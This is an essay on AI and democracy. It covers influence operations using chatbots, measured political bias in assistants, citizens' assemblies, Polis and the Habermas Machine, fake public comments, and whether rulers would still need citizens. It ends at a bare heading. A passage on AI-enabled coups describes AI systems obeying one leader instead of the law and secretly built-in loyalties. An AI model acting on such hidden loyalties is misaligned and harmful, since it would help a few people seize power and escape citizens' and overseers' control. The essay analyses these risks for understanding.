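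Foreign governments have mainly used AI to produce material that looks trustworthy. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. According to Ahmed, the operators tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and set up a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some of the Russian claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranians' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

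Besides producing text, these operations had to make people believe the source, so they borrowed the credibility of real newspapers and a research centre. OpenAI could report only the operations it detected on its own service, and operators who run an open model on their own computers avoid that scrutiny.

### The companies behind the assistants

The company that runs a popular AI assistant already has voters' attention, while a campaign or a foreign government has to find a way to reach them. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues in "Generative AI and Political Power", an essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, that the few companies that control AI tools could gain political influence through what those tools tell people. Search engines have some of this power too, but they usually show links to several publishers that users can compare, whereas an assistant tends to give one answer in its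 own words.

Elon Musk's company xAI provided a crude example in May 2025, when its chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once because the claims were out of place. A company that wanted to influence an election would presumably be more careful.

Assistants can also lean to one side without any such plan. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant. Telling the models to be neutral reduced it.

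Another test produced more favourable results. In November 2025, Anthropic gave leading models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and measured whether they helped both sides equally. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 and 95 for Anthropic's own models, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade most of the answers. The two tests also measure different things. A model could write equally good essays for and against a tax cut but still lean to one side when somebody asks what the tax cut would do.

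Neither test measures accuracy, which can also differ between the parties. In the experiments by Lin's team, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones, in all three countries and across models. An assistant may also favour well-known candidates because its training data are old. Anthropic tested Claude with more than 600 questions about the 2026 midterms to check whether it searched the web for current information. Without a search, it could leave out a candidate who had recently entered the race.

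People outside the companies also influence AI's answers. Xinhua reports that groups on the left and right now advise candidates on how to change what AI tells voters about them. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs one of the groups on the right.

Velez and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test the fear that a company could secretly change public opinion, and they consider the result fairly reassuring. But a small effect matters more when it reaches many people. If half of all voters used one assistant, and a hidden instruction switched the votes of 1 percent of those users, the margin would move by one percentage point, more than the imagined campaign achieved with its 330,000 conversations in Wisconsin. The true effect could be zero, and people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. Still, a rival party could not cancel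 such an effect with the same effort, because it does not own an assistant that half of voters use.

Competition and outside checks could limit this power. Users who notice bias can switch to another assistant, and Velez and colleagues point out that independent auditors can ask a chatbot the same questions every week to see whether its answers become more political. These checks work best against a sudden change at one company. They are much weaker if most assistants share a slant, as Westwood's participants thought they did. A user who switched would then get much the same answer, and an auditor who looked only for changes would find none.

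## Public deliberation, protected from AI or expanded by it

Lessig and Schmidt both want citizens to deliberate more, but they disagree about AI's role. Lessig proposes "protected democratic deliberation" in bodies like citizens' assemblies, because he thinks AI already overwhelms the judgment of the wider public. Schmidt wants to use AI to extend deliberation from a few hundred people to millions. Assemblies have existed long enough to show how often governments act on their advice. The AI tools are newer and have mostly been used with a few thousand people at a time.

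### How a citizens' assembly works

According to *Underestimated effects of AI on democracy, and a gloomy scenario*, an assembly has three defining features: organisers select the members at random, the members study and discuss a topic, and they then publish recommendations.

Suppose a government wants advice on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. The organisers write to 20,000 randomly chosen households, and 1,000 people volunteer. A second draw picks 100 of the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Over several weekends, the members question experts, drivers, shopkeepers and residents. They talk in groups of about eight with a facilitator, who stops confident speakers from taking over. Then they draft recommendations, vote on them and publish the results. The government's response depends on what it has promised, which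 is often only a written reply.

The second draw corrects only for traits that the organisers measure. People who ignored the letter are probably less interested in politics, and quotas for age or region do not correct for that. Chance can also make the group unrepresentative. If the country is evenly divided, even a perfectly random group of 100 will have at least 60 members on one side about once in 18 draws. A vote of 52 to 48 in an assembly is therefore poor evidence of what the whole country would decide.

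In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels that have met worldwide. They think assemblies can reduce polarisation and build trust, but acknowledge that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to expand.

### Ireland, Iceland and France

Ireland has the best-known successes. Its Constitutional Convention, which began in 2012, had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79 percent of its members backed same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64 percent of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the issue, and in May 2018 two thirds of voters removed the constitutional ban. By the end of the year, parliament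 had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

Irish voters sometimes reject what assemblies propose. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73 percent voted against another of the convention's proposals, to lower the minimum age for presidents. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a third assembly's work, although the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care.

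Iceland tried a more ambitious approach after its banks collapsed in 2008, asking citizens to draft a new constitution. About 950 people, most of them chosen at random, met for a day in 2010 to discuss what it should contain. Voters then elected 25 citizens to write it. The Supreme Court annulled that election because of procedural flaws, so parliament appointed nearly the same people. They posted drafts online, invited comments and finished within four months. In an advisory referendum in 2012, two thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it.

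In France, 150 people chosen by lot produced 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or to voters, or to enact them directly by regulation. He rejected three immediately, and ministers and legislators weakened or dropped many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. At their last meeting, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

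Paris has since given its citizens' assembly a more secure role by writing a permanent assembly into the city's rules in 2021. Claudia Chwalisz describes the assembly in an essay for *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Its members later drafted a bill on homelessness in workshops with politicians and civil servants, who helped them turn 43 ideas into 20 measures. The city council adopted the bill in July 2024. Chwalisz believes this was the first time a major political body had directly passed a law written by a citizens' assembly.

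An assembly's advice can change the law even when it isn't binding. It helps if politicians have a reason to want the advice and a clear way to act on it. Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, which let politicians leave two divisive questions to the voters. But governments may hold assemblies on subjects where they already expect change, so the Irish results do not prove that the assemblies caused the reforms. Polls showed support for some change to the abortion law before the assembly met, although its recommendation went further than many politicians had expected.

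The Canadian province of British Columbia promised in advance that any new voting system its 2004 citizens' assembly recommended would go straight to a referendum, which left politicians no discretion over whether to hold one. Almost 58 percent of voters supported the recommendation, but the government had set the threshold at 60 percent, so the voting system stayed the same.

### Polis and Taiwan

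Polis, Schmidt's main example of deliberation on a larger scale, is an open-source program for finding agreement among people who disagree. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) explains that participants cannot reply to one another, which reduces the opportunities for trolling. The software then places people with similar votes close together on a map, divides them into groups and shows which statements the groups agree on.

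Suppose Polis finds one group of 600 people and another of 300, and both groups vote on two statements. The first statement has the support of 95 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller one. The second has the support of 70 percent of each. Overall, 70 percent of participants support each statement, so an ordinary poll would rank them equally. Polis can instead multiply each statement's support in the two groups, which gives 0.19 for the first and 0.49 for the second. The second ranks higher because the larger group's size no longer makes up for weak support in the smaller one.

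Volunteer programmers in Taiwan built a consultation process called vTaiwan around Polis. In 2015 they used it to discuss Uber, whose arrival had angered taxi drivers. Participants split into two groups, with about twice as many opposing Uber as favouring it. Members of both groups then began writing statements that could win votes from the other side, and seven gained almost universal approval. Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister, took these statements to talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. RadicalxChange's *Reactive vs Co-Creative Democracy* reports that the government ratified the consensus in May 2016 and that no litigation followed.

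Some of the agreement was shallow. One of the seven statements was a call for "a fair regulatory regime", which hardly anyone would oppose and which does not specify what is fair. Others were more useful, such as a proposal to let drivers work for several platforms. The consensus also did not end the conflict, since Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 after Taiwan sharply raised fines for unlicensed transport. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the Uber consultation, warns that the algorithm's influence is hard to separate from that of the platform's design, its users and the issue itself.

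Politics could also undo a successful discussion. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". About 450 people used vTaiwan to agree on rules for selling alcohol online, a question that had been stuck for years. They proposed that buyers pay by credit card and collect their drinks at convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put the proposal into a bill, but a new president took office in 2016 and withdrew all pending bills, and the rules never became law.

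Schmidt's statement that Polis has engaged "as much as half of Taiwan's population" is wrong. vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak, or 1 percent of the population, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang helped to write. The figure of one half is for Join, a government website for petitions and comments on regulations. Join used Polis only sometimes. Even for Join, the figure counts everyone who has ever used the site, and Tang calls them visitors. About 11,000 people visit it on an average day.

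Far fewer people took part in a typical Polis discussion. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* puts the number in the Uber consultation at 3,000, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* puts it at more than 4,500. Even the higher figure is only about one in 5,000 Taiwanese. Taiwan shows that a few thousand volunteers can help settle a technical dispute, which is useful but far from having the whole country deliberate.

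Join has one advantage over vTaiwan. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, the participating agency must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. When one petition called for caning drunk drivers and child abusers, more than 10,000 people voted in the discussion and agreed mostly on ways to prevent these crimes, such as alcohol locks for cars.

### The Habermas Machine

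Polis can find agreement only on statements that participants have written. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on an AI system that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion.

In the experiments, small groups answered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person typed a short opinion. One language model used these opinions to write many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and showed the group the statements that ranked highest. The members then ranked these themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a revised version. The process took about 15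 minutes per question.

The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. In the main comparison, with 439 participants, a human mediator also wrote statements and earned a bonus if the group liked them. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. When the process was repeated with 200 people representative of the British population, opinions in different groups again moved closer together on some topics.

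The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison does not show that AI is better than an experienced mediator. The participants also never spoke to one another or heard from experts. They could all have endorsed a clear and fair statement that rested on a false belief.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether the Habermas Machine could work for very large groups. The paper starts with the difficulty, described by the political scientist James Fishkin, of combining equality, mass participation and careful discussion. An election offers equality and mass participation, while an assembly offers equality and careful discussion. The Habermas Machine might offer all three because a computer can read a million opinions.

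But a million people cannot read one another's opinions, so they would depend on the machine to know what others think. In a group of five, members can easily notice if the statement leaves out someone's objection. The simulated election also resembles the imaginary AI that predicts citizens' preferences and governs accordingly, except that participants in the experiments could reject the prediction, because they ranked and criticised the actual statements. A larger system would need to keep that check, perhaps by having many random groups of five review the final text.

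### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent projects have used AI mainly to sort and summarise opinions. *The Consensus Algorithm* describes how Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis and tools from Google's Jigsaw unit in 2025 to plan its next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, and more than half of their roughly 4,000 ideas won at least 80 percent approval. That is impressive participation for a local plan, but people agree more easily that a city needs more doctors than on who should pay for them. In SayIt's *Conversation with Rory Truex* (2025), Tang said work was under way to hold similar discussions in all 435 American congressional districts.

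*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives two other American examples. California used AI to analyse a public discussion about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to read more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. In Britain, a government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials who checked its work found much the same themes.

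Citizen juries, which are smaller versions of assemblies, have also used AI. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) reports on a jury of Brussels residents who considered whether an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages. The organisers used generative AI and speculative fiction to help people imagine the consequences.

None of these projects had a comparison group that discussed the same question without AI, so they cannot show whether AI improved the decisions. They mainly show that AI lets officials read comments they would otherwise have skimmed. AI may also discourage people from taking part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected its quality to be lower. The effect was weaker among people with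 favourable views of AI, so using it could change who takes part.

### Who chooses the topic, the experts and the model

An assembly shielded from lobbyists and chatbots still depends on its organisers. The French government set the target for its climate convention, whose members had to find ways of cutting emissions by 40 percent from their 1990 level, and a committee of organisers arranged the first expert hearings. If organisers invite six economists who favour a road charge and one who opposes it, selecting the members at random will not make the result fair.

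Members of a citizens' assembly can request their own witnesses, and opposing sides can each nominate half the speakers. The German-speaking region of Belgium goes further and lets a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, pick the topics for its assemblies. These arrangements work only if the officials who set them up accept topics they would rather avoid.

Using AI to summarise public comments adds a decision about how much space each concern gets, which is harder for participants to inspect. Weinberg imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transport plan, 200 of whom worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A 1,000-word summary that gave every comment equal space would devote 20 words to that worry, and might merge it into a general remark about "community impact", even though those 200 people may know something the others do not.

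A system can also give minorities too much weight. The Habermas Machine's first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but the statements it wrote after members had submitted criticisms overweighted the minority. Whoever trains or instructs the model makes a political decision about how much space a minority deserves.

Weinberg fears that private suppliers will answer this question by default. Public bodies often lack staff who can evaluate the software, and they waive or barely use their right to audit it. There is an international standard for monitoring election technology, but none for AI in deliberation. He proposes independent tests of whether a system preserves rare views as well as human summarisers do. He also proposes letting participants see how the system classified their comments and report mistakes, which would let the 200 residents object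 before the report reached the council.

### Members' own assistants

Juries are easier to protect than the assemblies Lessig compares to them. A criminal trial often lasts a few days, and a judge can punish jurors who look up the case. In 2012, an English court jailed a juror for six months for doing so. The Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion over about five months, and its members went home in between. Confining them for that long would exclude people with jobs or children.

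An assembly member can go home and ask an AI assistant to explain the evidence or write a speech for the next meeting. Most people seldom discuss politics with their assistants, but assembly members have good reason to ask about one political topic repeatedly. If most of them used the same assistant, its slant could influence the assembly even if the assistant's owner never contacted a member.

A ban on AI assistants would be hard to enforce and would hurt members who need help with difficult documents. The organisers could instead provide one assistant for everybody, publish its instructions and sources, and let both sides test its answers. This would not stop private use, but members would at least have common facts to argue about. *A blueprint for using AI to strengthen democracy* (2026) warns of the alternative, in which each person's agent fits their existing views and the public breaks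 up into "a collection of private worlds".

Lessig himself accepts some uses of AI. In "Conversation Networks", another essay in the collection by Barry and colleagues, he joins Tang and Deb Roy of MIT in proposing a replacement for some of what social media does. Small groups would record their conversations and, with their consent, other groups would hear excerpts. Two hostile neighbourhoods could listen to each other this way before they met. AI would transcribe the recordings, find common themes and do other routine work. The three complain that existing tools cannot easily exchange data, so a theme found in recorded conversations does not automatically become a statement for people to vote on in Polis.

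The essay rejects AI that comes between members of an assembly or judges what other people feel or want. That seems to rule out the Habermas Machine, which works by predicting what each member will like, though the essay calls the machine a promising subject of research.

Chwalisz and colleagues make a similar distinction for a different reason. They think an assembly should leave its members better at reasoning, listening and settling disagreements, and they compare these abilities to muscles that weaken without use. Live translation helps members talk to each other, but an AI that writes a member's contribution deprives them of practice. They present the link between stronger skills and better decisions as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by giving some assemblies AI drafting tools and others only translation.

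### Are small groups the wrong focus?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think researchers on AI and democracy pay too much attention to random selection and reasoned discussion. In their view, people form political beliefs mostly as members of families, churches, unions and parties, and pursue their interests by competing for power. Election losers accept the result because their party will survive and may win next time. A temporary assembly cannot offer them that chance, so Farrell and Han think assemblies may supplement party competition but cannot replace it.

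Farrell and Han's disagreement with the Habermas Machine's creators, Tessler and colleagues, is clearest in a case that both discuss, the American system for deciding who receives a donated kidney. Doctors, patients and donor families argued over a new formula for at least ten years. Tessler and colleagues see the delay as a serious limitation that AI might remove. Farrell and Han think the long argument was valuable because it turned people with conflicting interests into a community that could accept a compromise. Patients died while waiting, which is a strong reason to prefer speed. But if AI had produced the formula in 15 minutes, there might have been no one to defend it when the first group of patients complained.

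Ireland's experience suggests that assemblies and movements can need each other. Campaigners had opposed the abortion ban since voters added it to the constitution in 1983, and they were mainly responsible for winning the referendum. The assembly gave cautious politicians a reason to hold it. In France, no comparable movement backed the climate convention's 149 proposals as a package, and industries had time to lobby against them one by one.

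The lack of lasting allies is a bigger problem for Lessig than for Schmidt, because Lessig wants assemblies to make decisions that wealthy donors oppose.

### More referendums, with less discussion

AI might expand participation without expanding deliberation. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) expects AI to make citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent. A language model can draft a legally sound proposal, which used to require lawyers. It can also direct volunteers to the streets where people are most likely to sign and write a different message for every voter. Altman's earlier research found that such votes can relieve public anger between elections, but only if civil society is strong and people discuss the question properly. He fears that AI will weaken both, as unions and community groups, which need weeks to call a meeting, compete with software that works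 in seconds.

His evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Campaigns still need many volunteers or a lot of money to collect signatures in Switzerland, which requires 100,000 within 18 months for a constitutional initiative, and in California, which requires more than half a million for a constitutional amendment. Collecting them would be easier if people could sign online, since chatbots are good at persuading people to sign online petitions.

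Altman probably overestimates the effect of personalised messages, which worked little better than general ones in the experiments on persuasion. But chatbots changed opinions most on unfamiliar questions, and ballot measures often involve such questions. Two of the examples he uses to warn about rushed votes, from Hungary and Qatar, were organised by governments, so they are weak evidence about citizens' initiatives.

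He proposes labels on AI-generated political content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns and a compulsory period of public debate before each vote. Oregon's citizen panels would fit well into such a period. Several times since 2010, a panel of about 20 to 24 voters, chosen by lot, has studied a ballot measure for several days and written a page of findings for the official pamphlet sent to every voter. The findings are only advisory, but millions of people can use them.

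### Fake comments and proof of identity

Automated participation was a problem before ChatGPT. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million in favor of repeal, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit another 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

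Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same sentences. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to send 1,001 different comments to a federal website about Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. He then told the government and asked it to remove them. Today's models write far better, and someone could use the same method against Polis. A few thousand fake accounts could form their own opinion group and block every statement it opposed.

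One response is to verify who is taking part. Requiring an official identity document would stop most fakes, but it would also exclude people without one and frighten those who want to criticise their employer or the police. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" in 2024 to avoid these problems. A trusted body, such as a government office, would check once that someone is a real person and give them a digital credential. A consultation website could then confirm that each commenter is a different person without learning who they are.

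Such credentials would limit how many comments each person could submit but would not ensure that the person wrote them. A company could pay 10,000 people to submit text from its AI, and some holders would lend or sell their credentials. An issuer could also refuse credentials to its opponents, so relying on a single issuer would be risky.

Random selection solves more of the problem, because people can take part only if they are invited, however many fake accounts they control. Taiwan used this method in 2024 when it asked the public what to do about fraudulent online advertisements. The Renovator reports that the organisers contacted a random sample of citizens by text message. About 450 of those who responded then discussed the question in small video groups, on a Stanford platform where AI helped to moderate. They supported making online platforms liable for losses from the advertisements,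 and parliament included such liability in a new anti-fraud law that July.

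## Whether rulers would still need the people

Citizens who vote, sign petitions or sit in an assembly rely on the government to act on the result. Governments do so partly because they need their citizens, who staff offices and factories, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. This gives citizens leverage, because a ruler who loses their cooperation also loses money, soldiers and control.

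The argument that AI threatens this leverage has four steps:

1. Rulers grant and respect rights partly because they need people's work, taxes, military service and obedience.
2. AGI and capable robots could supply these things or make them unnecessary.
3. Rulers would then lose less by ignoring citizens or taking away their rights.
4. The pressure that sustains democracy would therefore weaken, even if no law changed.

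If rulers respect elections mainly out of habit or conviction, the people's loss of leverage might change little. Without capable robots, AI would weaken people's leverage as workers and taxpayers sooner than their leverage as soldiers.

### Losing leverage slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how citizens could lose their leverage over government without anyone plotting to take it or changing the constitution. For example, a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, educating children would add little to that revenue.

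Soldiers and police officers also restrain a government, because they can refuse orders and because a government that mistreats their families risks a mutiny. Automated forces would remove both restraints.

Sharing the wealth could make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if citizens lived on payments from a state that taxed AI, the state would have economic leverage over them instead. Competition also makes it hard to resist replacing people with AI, since a country that kept human officials and soldiers for the sake of democracy might fall behind its rivals.

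The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a more extreme outcome that he calls a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic. He argues that owners of capital, skilled people and labourers have always depended on one another. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He compares ordinary people to Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords stopped mattering once conscripted peasants had modern rifles, and who soon lost their place in society.

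Even so, rulers would need somebody's cooperation. Carvalho warns that a few AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a country's access to their systems. The owners of those companies might gain the leverage that workers lost, and they would want courts to protect their property from the government. Parts of the liberal order could survive for their benefit, much as Britain before 1832 had elections, a parliament and independent judges although very few people could vote.

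*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted technological progress with a gradual loss of human power. That combination is open to doubt, because mass unemployment would probably arrive while most voters, soldiers and power station engineers were still human, and they could use their remaining leverage to slow the process or change its direction. A gradual loss of power is most plausible if each step looks harmless or brings people obvious benefits.

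### Losing it suddenly

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could seize power. Coups have usually needed officers to give orders, soldiers to follow them and officials to run the government afterwards. The Moscow plotters of 1991 failed partly because soldiers and television staff would not cooperate. If AI did this work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could attempt a coup with far fewer people.

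The danger would be greatest if the AI systems in an army or government obeyed one leader instead of the law. Someone might also secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others trusted, or a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

A smaller plot is also easier to keep secret. If each participant has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a plot, a plot that needs 5,000 people would stay secret less than 1 percent of the time, while one that needs 50 would do so about 95 percent of the time. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

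An AI-enabled coup could come before AI has replaced most workers, in which case its leaders would still need those workers. In March 1920, right-wing plotters took control of Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but a general strike and uncooperative civil servants brought them down within days. To survive similar resistance, the leaders of an AI-enabled coup would need systems that could keep the country running without the strikers, or enough force to make people go back to work.

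### Democracy as a promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known theory of why elites share power. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) treats democratization as a decision by a rich elite that fears revolution. The elite can pay people off, give them the vote or repress them. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2024), a lecture slide deck, compares the costs of these choices.

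A hypothetical country of 100 people has a total income of $1 million a year. Twenty rich people receive $30,000 each and run the government, and 80 poor people receive $5,000 each. A revolution would destroy half the economy for good. The poor would divide the remaining $500,000 and get $6,250 each, so they would gain by revolting.

Let θ be the rich's share of income and μ the share that a revolution would destroy. The poor divide 1 − θ of the original income before a revolution and 1 − μ of it afterwards, so they gain from a revolution whenever μ is smaller than θ, as in this example, where μ is 0.5 and θ is 0.6.

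The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they offer to redistribute. A 30 percent tax on all incomes, shared equally, would leave each poor person with $6,500 and each rich person with $24,000. The poor would prefer this to a revolution if they could trust it to last. But suppose they can organise a revolution only in one year out of five, perhaps when a recession or a war has weakened the government. The rich can stop paying as soon as the danger passes. If the poor had $6,500 only in the dangerous years, they would average $5,300 a year, and revolution would still be the better choice for them.

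In the model, an elite solves this problem by giving poor people the vote, which makes its promise believable. Poor people are the majority, so they can then set the tax themselves and count on $6,500 every year.

Instead of sharing power, the rich could pay for repression by a force strong enough to prevent revolution. If that force costs each rich person $8,000 a year, they keep $22,000, less than the $24,000 they would have under democracy, so they extend the vote. If it costs only $2,000, they keep $28,000 and have no financial reason to share power.

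Elites can make a similar calculation after democracy has begun, and this case is more relevant to today's democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson expect coups when high taxes give the rich a reason to oppose democracy and a recession leaves them with less to lose from turmoil. In Argentina, universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, and coups followed in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

The model treats the rich as a single player that cares only about income. In practice, elites disagree, and some have had their own reasons to want more voters. Acemoglu mentions a theory that a wider franchise helped elites by reducing costly political favours, and another that elites supported it because they profited from an educated workforce. AGI would weaken the second motive as well, since elites would need educated workers less.

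### Cheaper repression and cheaper generosity

AI could lower the cost of repression, for instance by letting a small staff watch a whole population. It could also make it easier for the rich to afford giving money to the poor. Suppose AI raises each rich person's income in the example to $300,000 while the poor still receive $5,000. Paying every poor person an extra $1,500 would cost each rich person $6,000, which is 2 percent of their income, down from 20 percent before AI.

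However, sharing power would become much more expensive. If poor voters kept the 30 percent tax, each rich person would lose about $71,000 a year after receiving an equal share of the revenue. The cheapest choice for the elite could be to keep everybody comfortable but ignore what they voted for, which would create a hollowed order with good public services.

Greater inequality would also give the poor more to gain from a revolution. In the model, the rich now receive about 94 percent of all income, so the poor would gain from a revolution even if it destroyed nine tenths of the economy. But every attempted revolution in the model succeeds by assumption, and automated security forces could make success very unlikely.

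Saudi Arabia is a partial precedent. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits, but offered no elections for a national parliament. *Position*, the paper that proposes token taxes, is therefore misleading when it says that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Rulers who do not depend on taxes from their citizens can still treat those citizens generously, but the citizens have no reliable way to make the generosity continue.

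### Soldiers and the vote

History offers some evidence on whether people gain rights when rulers need them, and military service is the best-studied case. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examined 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies mostly fed themselves from the land around them, so an army of millions would soon have starved. After 1859, when France first made major military use of railways, the great powers' wartime armies averaged about two million more men. The share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points, compared with an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 percent.

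After about 1970, precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful, and the share fell back to roughly its earlier level. The estimate for this later period is less certain because the great powers fought few wars. The study supports the claim that technology affects how many soldiers rulers need, but it does not test whether those soldiers gained political rights.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether governments were more likely to extend the vote when they had conscription. It used 1,371 yearly observations of countries where some men still lacked the vote, including 47 extensions of the franchise. Without conscription, the probability of an extension in any year was about 1.5 percent. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime, a difference that could be due to chance, and 11.9 percent during a war. Governments seem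 to have offered the vote when they were asking men to risk their lives. Conscription did not make governments more likely to extend the vote to women alone, which fits this explanation because very few countries conscripted women.

But the same study found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy in general. Germany, for example, gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, after the war with France, but it was not fully democratic because the emperor still chose the chancellor. Conscription did not protect democracies from coups either, and conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973.

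A simple theory of leverage also has trouble explaining what happened as mass armies declined. Democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe after the great powers had begun to need fewer soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Rights can evidently outlast a form of leverage that helped people win them, at least while governments still need workers and taxpayers.

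### Factory workers

Industrial workers had leverage because thousands of them worked in one place, where they could organise and stop production. In "Industrialization and Democracy" (2024), the political scientist Sam van Noort studied 145 countries from 1845 to 2015 and found that they tended to be more democratic when a larger share of their workers were in manufacturing. This held even when he compared each country with its own past.

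Such a comparison rules out fixed differences between countries, such as geography, but industrialisation also brought cities, schools and newspapers, whose effects are hard to separate from those of factory work. The decline of factory work has not simply reversed the effect, either. The United States still holds elections, although manufacturing now employs less than a tenth of its workers, down from nearly a third around 1950. Most people who left the factories, or never worked in them, found other paid work and still pay taxes. AGI would be a harder test because it could replace those jobs too.

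### Oil money

Oil states are the closest existing case of governments that can fund themselves without taxing their people's work. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for strong security forces. It may also slow the growth of the industrial and service jobs that help people organise.

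Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. In general it did not, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

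Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Foreign companies had previously kept much of the profit, so averaging over two centuries could hide a recent effect. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the money. A state that owns the AI industry would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If private companies kept the profits, the government would depend on those companies instead.

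*Gradual Disempowerment* uses oil states to illustrate its argument, but this dispute makes them weaker evidence. The comparison may also understate the effect of AI, because oil revenue pays for police and soldiers but cannot replace them, and the oil industry itself needs workers. When workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez in December 2002, production collapsed. Chávez stayed in power and dismissed about 18,000 of them, but only after months of severe economic damage. If AI had run the company, his government would not have faced that threat.

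### Do votes have force of their own?

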